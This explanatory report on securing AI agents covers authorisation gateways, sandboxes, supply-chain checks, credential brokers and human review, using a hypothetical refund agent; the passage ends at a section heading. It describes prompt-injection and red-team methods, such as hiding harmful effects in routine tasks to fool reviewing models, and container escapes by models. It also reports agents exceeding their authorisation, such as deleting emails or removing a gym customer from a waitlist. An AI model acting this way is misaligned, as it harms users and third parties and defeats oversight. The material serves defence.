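# Security controls for AI agents beyond authorisation: sandboxing, signed software, SBOM checks, secrets protection and human review

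## What an agent deployment contains and what authorisation decides

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on other systems. It can query a database, run a program, send an email or move money, and it chooses among these actions as it works instead of following a path its developers fixed in advance. An organisation can put an authorisation layer between the model and its tools, which allows or denies each requested action under a written policy. Access control of this kind is decades old and works fairly well for agents, but it covers less than people tend to expect. For example, a policy that lets an agent run scripts does not limit what those scripts do, and a refund limit does not determine whether a particular customer deserves a refund. Other controls address these gaps, including sandboxes, which limit the files, processes and networks a program can reach,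 checks on the origin and contents of the agent's software, protection for passwords and keys, and human review before high-stakes actions.

### The parts of a deployment

The model only produces text. Software called the harness connects it to its instructions, its tools and its execution environment, which is the laptop, server or container where code runs. The harness assembles the model's input, picks out the requests in the model's output, passes them on and feeds the results back. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, warns that a harness provides no isolation by itself. Any isolation comes from the execution environment and the controls around it.

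A tool call is a structured request from the model to run a named function with given parameters. The deploying organisation writes some of the functions, and others come from third parties, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server gives the harness a list of its tools, each with a name, a schema of the expected parameters and usually a plain-language description. The list can change over time. Some entries also include annotations about how the tool behaves, which the specification tells clients to distrust unless they trust the server. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. People also mix tools from several servers in one session,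 and a post on the official MCP blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) argues that the risk therefore belongs to the whole session, not to any single server.

Credentials complete the deployment. These are the keys, passwords and tokens that other systems accept as proof that a request may go ahead.

Consider an online shop that runs an order-support agent. The agent has six tools, and the shop has written a policy for each.

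| Tool | What it does | What the policy permits |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Returns a customer's message and attachments | Any open ticket |
| `read_order` | Returns items, prices, address and payment status | Orders belonging to the customer on the ticket |
| `run_script` | Runs a short script, for instance to work out a partial refund | Any script under a size limit |
| `read_pdf` | Turns an attached PDF into text, using a third-party package that the shop installs as an MCP server | Attachments on the current ticket |
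| `send_email` | Sends a message to a customer | Only the address on the order |
| `issue_refund` | Returns money through the shop's payment provider | Up to £100, to the original card, with a reason code from a fixed list |

A customer writes that a £38 kettle arrived cracked and attaches the delivery note as a PDF. The harness gives the model the shop's instructions, the ticket and the tool definitions. The model requests the order record, then the contents of the PDF, and receives both as text. It then outputs a call to `issue_refund` with the order number, amount, currency and reason code "damaged". No money has moved yet, because the call is still only text. The harness submits the call to the authorisation layer. If the layer allows it, the harness attaches the shop's credential and sends the request to the payment provider, which makes the transfer. The confirmation returns to the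 model as text, and the model then drafts an email.

Surapani and colleagues treat this moment of invocation as the basic unit of analysis for agent security. The model proposes an action, and the system around it must then determine whose authority the agent is acting under and whether that authority covers the call.

### Prompt injection, and safeguards that only shift the odds

Customers write the shop's tickets and supply its PDFs, and the model reads both in the same input as the shop's own instructions. Prompt injection is text that reaches the model and steers it against its operator's intent. It is direct when an attacker types it to the agent, and indirect when it is in content the agent fetches, such as a web page, a file or a tool result. Surapani and colleagues treat injection as a way to bypass authorisation, because it lets an outsider use the authority of whoever the agent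 works for.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models of the 2025 generation. Attacks succeeded against every model, in 0.5% of attempts against the most resistant and 8.5% against the least. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so a stranger attacking a real deployment would probably succeed less often.

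Newer models resist prompt injection better, though unevenly. According to The Decoder, attackers had no success against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan they succeeded 2.0% of the time when allowed 15 attempts. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), are about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones, which are the kind the order-support agent mostly faces. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of longer office tasks from the vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including one of Google's Gemini 4 models.

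Small success rates add up when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 92% for *p* = 0.5% and *n* = 500. Real attempts are not independent, and a few skilled people probably had a disproportionate influence on the competition's results, but successes there still grew roughly in proportion to attempts.

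Instructions to the model have the same weakness. Telling it to ignore commands in tickets, or never to refund more than £100, makes bad calls rarer but doesn't rule them out. Model-based filters, which use a second model to screen text or proposed actions, are also probabilistic. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested a content-safety classifier on eight attacks against agents, and it flagged four. The attacks requested unauthorised actions in ordinary wording, so the text often contained nothing harmful for a classifier to detect. Kodathala also buried one malicious instruction in a growing log of harmless text. One model refused it at 500 tokens (a token is a short piece of text) but attempted the forbidden action at all three longer lengths, up to 48,000 tokens.

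Agents also overstep when no attacker is present. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 286 tasks in an environment that deliberately left the unauthorised action technically possible. In a typical overstep, an agent deletes emails when its user asked only for suggestions about what to delete. Across 6,864 runs with four models and three harnesses, agents exceeded what the user had authorised in 19.2%. In matched pairs of tasks, they did so more often under ordinary pressures of the work (23.5%) than under malicious injections (17.6%), so a defence designed only to detect attackers would miss much of the problem. More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall (19.3% at the low setting, 19.1% at the high one).

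An external control is a safeguard enforced outside the model, so it applies whatever the model outputs. It can be deterministic, meaning that the same request always gets the same answer. For example, "Deny if the amount exceeds £100" only compares two numbers, so the wording of a ticket can't change the result. A second model that screens tool calls is also external, but it is probabilistic. OpenAI separates enforced controls from advisory checks on these grounds, and recommends never relying on an advisory check alone to prevent an effect that must not happen automatically. A deterministic rule can still be badly written, in which case it gives the wrong answer every time.

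### How an authorisation layer reaches a decision

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation establishes whether that party may do this particular thing. An authorisation layer needs both. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, writes the decision as a function:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call. P is the agent's "passport", a signed record of its identity, permitted capabilities and limits. Π is the set of policy rules. The function returns a decision D (allow, deny or escalate to a person) and a log entry L.

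For the £38 refund, the layer first confirms that the passport is active and lists refunds among the agent's capabilities. It looks up the refund policy and denies the call if there is none. It then checks that the agent's identity has been verified strongly enough for this kind of action. It next applies the policy's rules on the parameters. Uchibeke's sample policy denies a call if the amount exceeds the per-transaction limit, the currency is unsupported or the reason code is not on the list. A call that passes these checks goes to a person if the passport requires approval, and otherwise goes ahead. The layer signs a log entry for every outcome. The rules are predictable because they contain only comparisons and membership tests, and the layer denies the call by default if anything is missing. In the version Uchibeke describes, escalation to a person was in the specification but not yet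 in the reference software, so deployers had to build that step themselves.

aiAuthZ, the gateway that Kodathala built, puts more weight on identity. Each user message carries a code computed with that user's secret key over the user's identifier, the session, a hash of the message, a single-use number and a timestamp. The gateway rejects messages more than 300 seconds old and numbers it has already received, and each tool call must cite the latest verified message. An injected line claiming that the owner approved something therefore changes nothing about whose permissions apply. The policy then checks the caller's role, the call's arguments and the rate of calls. Each log entry includes the hash of the one before it, so that a later edit breaks the chain.

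The identity check matters most when people with different rights share an agent. In a comparison on nine documented agent failures, Kodathala's full design blocked all nine, while a version with argument rules but no user identity blocked four. In the other five, someone impersonated the owner through a tool that the owner could legitimately use. The order-support agent benefits less from the check because it handles every ticket under the shop's own authority. Instructions injected through a ticket are carried out with that same authority, and only the rules on arguments and rates limit them.

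### What the aiAuthZ tests found

Kodathala tested 15 models from 2026 on eight attack scenarios, adapted from a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks attacking live agents. Each model faced each scenario five times and failed it if it made a dangerous tool call in any of the five runs. Among the models that completed all eight scenarios, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%. Price was a poor predictor of refusal, since the most expensive model refused half the attacks. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call from any model reached a tool, and the gateway's decision added at most 0.03 milliseconds.

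The zero follows almost by construction, as Kodathala acknowledges, because the test treated the caller as someone other than the owner and the policy denied that caller the tools the attacks required. The test does show that the wide differences between models stopped mattering at the tool boundary. Uchibeke's live contest has a similar limitation. Participants talked a banking agent into unauthorised transfers in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under a strict one. But Uchibeke, whose company runs the system, describes the strict policy as granting no capabilities and a limit of $0, so a shop that wants its agent to issue refunds could not use it.

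A more realistic test used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under prompt injection, with two models and 20 pairings of a user's task with an injected one in each condition. The gateway's main rule was a list of known payees. It blocked all seven of the models' attacker-directed calls, including payments, redirected transfers and two password changes. It also blocked a legitimate first-time payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack fell from 100% to 80% for both models. A drop of that size from one payment implies only about five such tasks, so the percentage is rough. No attacks had succeeded against either model without a defence, so on this test the gateway reduced task completion without lowering attack success. The comparison defence, spotlighting, marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions. It let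 two attacks through on one model.

The order-support agent would face the same trade-off. Its rule that refunds go only to the original card stops an attacker from having a refund sent to another account, but it also blocks a refund to an honest customer whose card has since been cancelled.

These results concern calls that pass through the gateway. When Kodathala tested two agent runtimes with their built-in shell, file and web tools enabled, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, and the gateway never received a request. A deployer has to disable the overlapping tools or make them useless, for example by routing all of the agent's network traffic through the gateway.

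### Failures in which every call passes

Even if the shop's policy is sensible and every call goes through it, its agent can still cause harm in at least four ways. These account for much of the agent's blast radius, which is the harm that remains possible once all enforced controls are in place.

The agent writes a script to add up a partial refund, and the policy permits scripts. The authorisation layer receives one call with the code as its argument. If a hostile ticket influenced that code, or the script loads a malicious library, the running program can read any file and contact any network that the server leaves open to it, without making another tool call. Uchibeke cites NVIDIA guidance that an application loses visibility once control passes to a subprocess. The boundary that failed is the execution environment, which needs a sandbox and an egress allowlist, a list of the network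 destinations the sandbox may contact.

A new release of the PDF reader could also copy customers' attachments to someone else while keeping the same name, parameters and returned text, so `read_pdf` would still pass the policy. Kodathala recounts that a package named postmark-mcp went through 15 clean releases before one that contained code to steal email, and that people downloaded tampered builds of LiteLLM, another software package, about 47,000 times in the three hours they were available. The weak boundary is between the shop and its software suppliers. The shop needs to check signatures, build records and the list of components before any new version runs. It also needs to vet the tool again when it changes, because a supplier can properly sign a harmful release.

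Someone who steals a credential can bypass the authorisation layer entirely. Suppose the payment key is stored in a settings file on the machine where scripts run. A permitted script reads the file and includes the key in its output, and somebody uses it from another computer. The payment provider accepts the key because it is valid, and the shop's log has no record of the transfers. The shop should keep the key out of the agent's reach, for instance with a credential broker, a trusted service that holds secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf. OpenAI advises against giving agents long-lived or shared credentials.

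Finally, the refund can be within the agent's permitted limits and still be wrong. It is for £38, on the original card, with an approved reason code, but the kettle in the customer's photograph is a different model from the one the shop sold. OpenAI describes a comparable case in which an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may be permitted, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, a layer that derives a certificate from the user's request and blocks calls outside it. That would stop a refund on a ticket that asked only for a change of address. It would not help with the kettle, because the customer did ask for a refund and the question is whether the claim is true. Checking each call separately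 would also miss a run of small refunds that are individually fine but add up to a large loss. The control for bad judgement within permitted limits is review by a person who can compare the claim with the order, at least for refunds large or unusual enough to justify the wait.

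## Choosing the controls a deployment needs

The choice of controls has to start from what a particular agent can do. The order-support agent, for example, needs a sandbox because it runs scripts and human review because it moves money. OpenAI offers three measures for this. An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. Its effective blast radius, introduced above, is the harm that its controls still allow. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

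A control can reduce one of these without affecting the others. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, with an independent approval before anything is sent. The approval limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read the sensitive records by then, and they could still leak through another permitted route.

### The procedure

1. List everything the agent can read, change and contact.
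2. List the untrusted inputs that can steer it.
3. For each path from an input to an effect, find the worst effect the agent can complete before an independent decision.
4. Assign a control to each path, as close as possible to the effect, and then repeat step 3 with the control in place.

The first list should be based on the tools and the machines they run on, because the written policy will understate what the agent can reach. The policy for `run_script`, for instance, covers only the script's size, not what the script can access from the server. The list should also include credentials, and OpenAI suggests asking which services an attacker could affect with each one. If an outside provider hosts the harness, the shop may be unable to inspect parts of the system and should ask what evidence the provider can supply.

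Tickets and attachments are the obvious untrusted inputs. `read_order` also returns untrusted text, even though it reads from the shop's own database, because customers typed the names and addresses in the order records. The supplier of the PDF reader can change both the tool's description and the text it returns.

A workable test of independence for step 3 is whether the decision would still be sound if the model were mistaken or manipulated. Review by a person who opens the order and looks at the photograph passes this test. A second request to the same model with the same ticket in its input fails. The £100 refund limit also fails, because a false claim can be for less than that.

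The shop's policy caps each refund at £100 but doesn't cap the total. If 300 open tickets concerned orders of £100 or more, the agent could pay out £30,000 overnight without anyone approving it. The shop could reduce that maximum to £1,000 by enforcing a daily limit where payments are made.

An agent's worst effect may also fall on someone other than its user. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, commented on a news report about an AI assistant that made changes in a gym's booking system without its user's explicit approval. The assistant reserved classes beyond the permitted timeframe and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not reverse what it had done. An assessment that covered only the user's calendar and account would have missed the harm to the other customer.

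For step 4, OpenAI recommends that the payment system enforce payment limits and that network controls block unapproved destinations. It also recommends recording an enforced limit, a required approval and a recovery path for each important boundary. Removing a tool sometimes takes less work than containing it. If a fixed formula could work out partial refunds, the shop could remove `run_script` and avoid most of the work of isolating it. Suppose the shop keeps the tool because its discounts change too often for a fixed formula. The procedure then gives this table.

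| Path | What can steer it | Worst effect before an independent decision | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` and `read_order` | Ticket text, and order fields that customers typed | A customer's details enter the model's input, from which a later email or script can carry them | Access only to that customer's orders; fewer fields in each result |
| `run_script` | Any text in the model's input | A script reads every file on the server and sends it anywhere | Sandbox; egress allowlist |
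| `read_pdf` | The attached PDF, or a new release from the supplier | The package copies every attachment it handles to an outsider | Checks on signatures, build records and components before a release runs; vetting of the tool; no network access |
| `send_email` | Any text in the model's input | A customer receives a false promise or private data, and the shop cannot recall the message | Recipient fixed to the address on the order; review of unusual messages |
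| `issue_refund` | A false claim or an injected instruction | £100 on every eligible order | Limits per refund and per day; human review |
| Payment key on the server | A script or package that can read the key | Someone makes transfers from another computer, up to whatever the payment provider allows | Credential broker; short-lived tokens |

Some harm is possible only when two rows of the table apply at once, which is why OpenAI wants tools tested in combination as well as alone. For example, a script could return the contents of a private file to the agent, which could then email them to the customer on the order, who might be the attacker. A sandbox with no private files would prevent this, but the egress allowlist would not, because the email goes through a tool the shop permits.

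Even with every control in the last column working, the agent could pay false claims up to the daily limit and send an email with serious errors to the correct customer. The harm it could still do is its effective blast radius. Someone responsible for the shop's money has to accept that risk or lower the limits until it is acceptable.

### Evidence from NVIDIA's red team

The table treats its rows as equals, and a shop with limited time needs to know where to begin. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, offers some evidence. The chipmaker's AI Red Team, which attacks systems in order to find their weaknesses, spent six months assessing agents that ranged from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. When the team could exploit an agent, it typically found the same failures, whatever harness the agent used:

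- The agent had no access control, so people with no business using it could do so.
- Its tools allowed arbitrary code execution.
- Nothing restricted its outbound network connections.
- It could reach secrets stored in plain text.

The team also described how much the controls slowed its testing, which is more useful for setting priorities than the failures alone. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test. Tight egress controls forced the testers to do everything through the agent, which made them slower and their results less reliable, but they could still often extract credentials through the chat window. The order-support agent has a similar channel in `send_email`, so an egress allowlist alone would leave the shop exposed.

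The testers reliably got past both instructions to the model and reviews by a second model. They presented a false context, built up gradually over a conversation, or hid a harmful effect inside a routine task. For instance, reviewing models tend to approve package installations because developers install packages all the time. NVIDIA therefore gives a rough order of importance, with access control first, followed by sandboxing, default-deny egress and protection of secrets. Restrictions on package sources, tools and storage come next, and the use of recent models comes last.

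NVIDIA states its ranking more confidently than its evidence supports. It doesn't report how many agents it assessed, how many it broke into, how often each failure appeared or how many agents with the same gaps resisted attack, so nobody can work out how much each gap raises the risk. References to an internal network suggest that the agents were NVIDIA's own, and most of them were connected to chat. NVIDIA's list of suitable sandboxes also includes its own product, OpenShell. The findings are a good reason to check these four things early, but they can't show how much more access control matters than a sandbox.

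NVIDIA's top recommendation also fits the shop poorly, because anyone who buys a kettle can open a ticket and the shop cannot restrict its agent to a few trusted users. It can apply a narrower version, in which a ticket gives the agent access only to that customer's orders and only named staff can change the agent's instructions and tools. Strangers will still be writing to the model, so the shop has to rely more on the sandbox, the egress allowlist and the protection of credentials than it would for an internal assistant.

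### What governments and industry bodies advise

The broadest official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate issued in May 2026 with two agencies from the United States and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, but the guidance creates no legal duty.

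Their recommendations cover most of the controls in the shop's table. They advise organisations to isolate agents, deny them write access to logs, and replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends. Organisations should also keep a registry of trusted third-party components and an allowlist of tool versions. They recommend that a person approve high-impact actions in advance, such as system resets, network egress and the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, never the agent. A person should also approve any request to delete logs.

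One of their hypothetical scenarios resembles the shop's situation. A support agent uses a third-party scheduling component that the organisation gave broad access at start-up without careful review. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on old authorisation decisions instead of checking each request again, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A shop with several agents should therefore add the connections between them to its list in step 1.

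The advice makes most sense as a starting point, because the same agencies also recommend phased deployment with gradually increasing autonomy. A strict reading would rule out the order-support agent, which reads home addresses and moves money. It would also leave little purpose for the approval steps and short-lived credentials that the agencies recommend for high-impact actions. The shop could start with an agent that only drafts refunds for staff to issue, then let it complete small refunds after some months of good results. An auditor could reasonably ask for a written reason for each increase in autonomy.

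OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has a voluntary *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* for 2026, and both OpenAI and the six agencies point readers to it. The agencies warn that OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications concentrates on weaknesses of the models and may miss attacks specific to agents, so a deployer should check that it is using the agentic list. Such a list works best as a check on a finished table. OpenAI's own list of eight failure classes can serve the same purpose. It covers runaway execution, in which repeated actions disrupt services or run up costs, and tampering with controls and logs, both of which the shop's table lacks.

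The US standards agency NIST has not finished its control overlays for AI agents. An overlay is a selection of controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, adapted to one kind of system. The project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), proposes one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. It was called COSAiS until 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed it after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". As of that October update, NIST had released a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but nothing comparable for agents. A supplier that claims to follow NIST's agent overlay should therefore explain which document it is using.

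*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies note that the practices may also apply to deployers.

### What the law requires

Binding law asks for less than the guidance, and much of it does not apply yet.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products that contain software. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it binds manufacturers, importers and distributors. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, quotes European Commission guidance that standalone software can be covered. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, and Jones Day (2026) notes that this duty extends to products already on the market. According to noze's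 *Cyber Resilience Act*, the essential requirements, which include an SBOM (a machine-readable list of a product's components), apply only from 11 December 2027. The Commission's guidance of July 2026 is not binding and changed neither date.

The shop uses its agent for its own support work and sells no software, so it is probably not a manufacturer under the Act. The company that makes the PDF reader may well be one if it sells the package in the EU. Until December 2027, the shop can't count on the Act to make that company produce an SBOM for the package, so the shop should ask for one in its contract.

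Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also stay alert to automation bias, which the article, as reproduced by activemind.legal, describes as the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. It did not change the wording of Article 14. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public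 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The law firm Garrigues gives education and employment as examples of Annex III fields. An agent that screens a shop's job applicants would therefore probably be on the list, but one that handles the shop's refunds probably would not. If the refund agent is not on the list, Article 14 does not require the shop to have a person review refunds, and the reason to do so is the money at stake.

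Article 4 of the AI Act, as amended in July, imposes a lighter duty that is not limited to high-risk systems. Organisations that deploy AI must take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who operate it, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. If the shop falls under the Act, this duty already covers the employees who supervise its agent. EU data-protection law also still applies to the customer records that the agent reads.

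US federal policy has moved away from uniform requirements. Agencies used to need a self-attestation from the producer before they could use certain third-party software (Inside Government Contracts, 2026). The producer declared on a standard form how it develops software, whereas automatic checks rely on signed statements about individual packages. On 23 January 2026, the White House budget office (OMB) rescinded the requirement in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). OMB called the old process unproven and burdensome, and said it neglected insecure hardware.

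Federal agencies must still keep a full inventory of their software and hardware and set assurance policies that match their own risks. They may continue using the form, and they may write contracts that require suppliers to provide an SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, the SBOM should describe the running production environment. The memorandum does not bind private buyers such as the shop, but a company that sells agents to the US government could face different terms from each agency.

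Both OMB and the six agencies refer readers to a 2025 draft of the minimum contents of an SBOM. In July 2026, the US cyber security agency CISA replaced the 2021 guidance with a revised baseline (Smith, 2026, *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*). New contracts should cite the revised baseline.

### What a small, read-only, internal agent can do without

Suppose the same shop has a second agent that answers staff questions about holidays and expenses. Its only tool searches a folder of policies that every employee may read. It cannot run code, write files or contact anything outside the company, and employees sign in to use it. The worst it can do is give a wrong or misleading answer, and an employee reads that answer before acting on it.

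This agent can do without several of the controls that the order-support agent needs:

- **A sandbox for code.** No tool runs code that the model writes. The harness still needs the ordinary protection that the company gives any internal server.
- **An approval queue.** There is no action to approve, and the employee who reads the answer already makes the independent decision.
- **A credential broker.** One expiring, read-only credential for one folder is enough, since a thief would gain only documents that all staff can see.
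- **A dedicated check of signatures and SBOMs before every release.** Fixed versions from a known source and the company's normal update process are proportionate, because a bad release would find little to steal and have no route for sending it out.

The last exemption depends on the network block, so the company has to enforce that block outside the agent. It should also keep the sign-in, a basic log and an inventory entry with a named owner. Being internal does not by itself protect an agent. NVIDIA's testers found several agents that held individual users' credentials and answered any authorised user of the internal network.

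Small changes can end the exemptions. If someone adds salary records to the folder, the agent must check what each employee may see, since the company can't undo a disclosure. A web search tool would send the text of each query outside the company and bring in untrusted pages. Updates can also end an exemption. OpenAI warns that a connector that is read-only today may later gain the ability to write, and recommends blocking any newly exposed action until the responsible owner has reviewed it. The company should go through the four steps again at that point.

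## Isolating the code the agent runs

The order-support agent's scripts need a sandbox because nobody can reliably tell from a script's text what it will do once it loads libraries and starts other programs. The sandbox applies the same limits to a running script whether it came from a legitimate ticket, a malicious one or a mistake by the model.

### What a sandbox enforces

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the hardware. A program can do arithmetic in its own memory without the kernel, but to open a file, start another program or contact a network, it has to make a request to the kernel, called a system call. A sandbox restricts what those calls can do.

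Linux has several mechanisms for isolating code. Namespaces give a program its own view of files, processes and networks, and hide everything else. Control groups cap its processor time and memory. Landlock restricts the paths it may read or write, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. Programs that a restricted script starts inherit its Landlock and seccomp limits, so the sandbox still restricts them when an authorisation layer can no longer track them.

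If a sandbox's rules let a refund script read only the order data, the kernel stops the script from opening the file with the shop's payment key. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, ran ten such checks on a Linux sandbox they had built, including reads outside the permitted folders, connections to unlisted hosts and attempts to exceed the memory and process limits. The sandbox enforced its policy in all ten. These checks show that the rules work as written, but they don't test for flaws in the kernel that applies them.

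### Four types of isolation

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the untrusted program can reach. (The host is the machine on which the sandbox runs.)

An operating-system sandbox runs the program directly on the host and applies rules to it. Seatbelt does this on macOS. On Linux, bubblewrap uses namespaces to limit what the program can see and can add a seccomp filter. The program still uses the host's kernel for everything the rules allow, so it can escape only through a kernel flaw or a gap in the rules. This type of sandbox adds very little overhead. Wang and Zheng's added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command and had no measurable effect on a database's throughput.

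A container uses much the same Linux mechanisms, plus a packaged set of files that stands in for a whole system. It also shares the host's kernel. In Wang and Zheng's tests, Docker, the best-known container software, took roughly a quarter of a second to run a command, about 44 times as long as their sandbox took to run the same one. In Docker, the database reached about 76% of its normal throughput.

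Containers often fail because they are misconfigured. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a benchmark of 18 container escapes. The models tested could often escape through mistakes that are common in practice, such as giving a container excessive privileges or access to the service that controls every container on the machine. None solved the hardest scenarios, and every successful escape used a previously disclosed flaw. Success rates rose when the models could use more computation per attempt.

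gVisor, an open-source tool from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) describes its two parts. Sentry, an ordinary program that acts as a small kernel, handles the container's system calls, and Gofer passes file requests to the host. Sentry still needs the host's kernel for some calls, and it doesn't support others at all, so some programs won't run. An attacker might have to compromise gVisor first and then find a second flaw to reach the host, as The Stack, a technology news site, explains.

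The extra layer slows some operations. For a healthcare deployment, *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and roughly 20 to 40% more time for sequential file reads. According to *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025), gVisor also has lower baseline memory performance than a plain container because it translates memory addresses twice.

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel. A hypervisor on the host uses processor features to isolate the guest from the host, and supplies the guest with virtual disks and other devices. A program that takes over the guest kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To escape, it must exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or its virtual devices, or make use of something the host shares with the guest.

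MicroVMs are virtual machines with most of the devices removed, which leaves less to attack. Amazon built one kind, Firecracker, for its cloud services. It boots in about 100 to 150 milliseconds and adds about 3 MB of memory per machine, compared with 131 MB for the general-purpose QEMU, according to *Firecracker* (2020). Disk access was its weak point at the time.

Separate kernels also help when workloads compete for the same hardware. *Locked In, Leaked Out* found that as up to seven other workloads joined a memory test one by one, containers and gVisor slowed down but Firecracker did not. But virtual machines can still share a file cache on the host. Kata Containers, which runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine, can serve the guest's files through a program on the host. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) examines how the host's cache of these files can leak information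 between workloads.

| Type | What it shares with the host | What an escape requires | Start-up | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel, and any files the rules expose | A kernel flaw or a gap in the rules | About 6 ms for Sandlock; about 30 ms for bubblewrap* | Almost none in the database test |
| Container | The kernel | A kernel flaw or excessive privileges | About 260 ms for Docker | About 24% lower database throughput |
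| gVisor | A smaller part of the kernel | A flaw in gVisor, and usually a second one in the host | About 200 ms* | Slower file reads and connections; some programs don't run |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, virtual devices and any shared folders | A flaw in one of these, or careless sharing | About 100–150 ms for Firecracker | About 3 MB of memory for Firecracker, far more for a full machine |

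The two figures with asterisks are approximations that Wang and Zheng list but did not measure. The rest come from different machines and years, so small differences between them mean little.

Start-up time matters most on a developer's computer, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. It should hardly affect the shop's choice. *Caging the Agents* puts the model's response time at 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so a customer would not notice another 150 milliseconds for start-up. If the agent ran one script for each of 300 tickets overnight, starting a fresh microVM every time would take 45 seconds in total.

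Wang and Zheng have an obvious interest in lightweight sandboxes, but they still recommend a microVM where hostile users share a machine. The shop's scripts are close to that case because strangers write the tickets that influence them.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a different type of isolation in each of its three main agent products. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains these choices in detail.

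In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The files last for one session. The code can't reach the user's computer, so the sandbox mainly protects Anthropic's systems and isolates customers from each other.

Claude Code, a tool for programmers, has to work on the user's machine. At first it could read files freely but asked permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic considered this workable because most users were developers who could read a command and judge its risk. Within weeks, however, users were paying less attention to the prompts, so Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Claude Code can now write inside the project folder without asking, and the sandbox blocks the network by default. A persuasive prompt injection or a careless approval may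 still cause a process outside the sandbox to run a particular command without it.

Claude Cowork does general office work on a desktop computer. Its typical user can't be expected to judge a command that searches for files and deletes them, so a permission prompt would offer little protection. Anthropic therefore put the agent in a full virtual machine, where it could reach only a folder the user had chosen and Claude's own settings folder. Nothing outside the virtual machine could grant a command an exception.

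That design originally ran the agent loop, the part of the harness that calls the model and carries out its requests, inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic later moved the loop onto the host and left code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help the user fix the fault. Anthropic considers the reduction in security small because the virtual machine still restricts the files and networks that the code can reach. But the loop no longer has that protection, so a flaw in it would expose the host directly.

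Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some need to work with other programs on the host. It treats them like any other software a user installs. The shop shouldn't copy this arrangement for its PDF reader, which is third-party code that opens files from strangers.

The choice between the developer sandbox and the virtual machine depended on whether the user could tell a safe command from a dangerous one. In the shop, nobody reads the refund scripts before they run. Customers never see them, and a support worker who did probably could not assess them. The shop therefore needs a boundary with no exceptions. Its agent runs on a server and needs no lasting workspace, so the closest model is the disposable environment of claude.ai.

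### Rules for files and lifetimes

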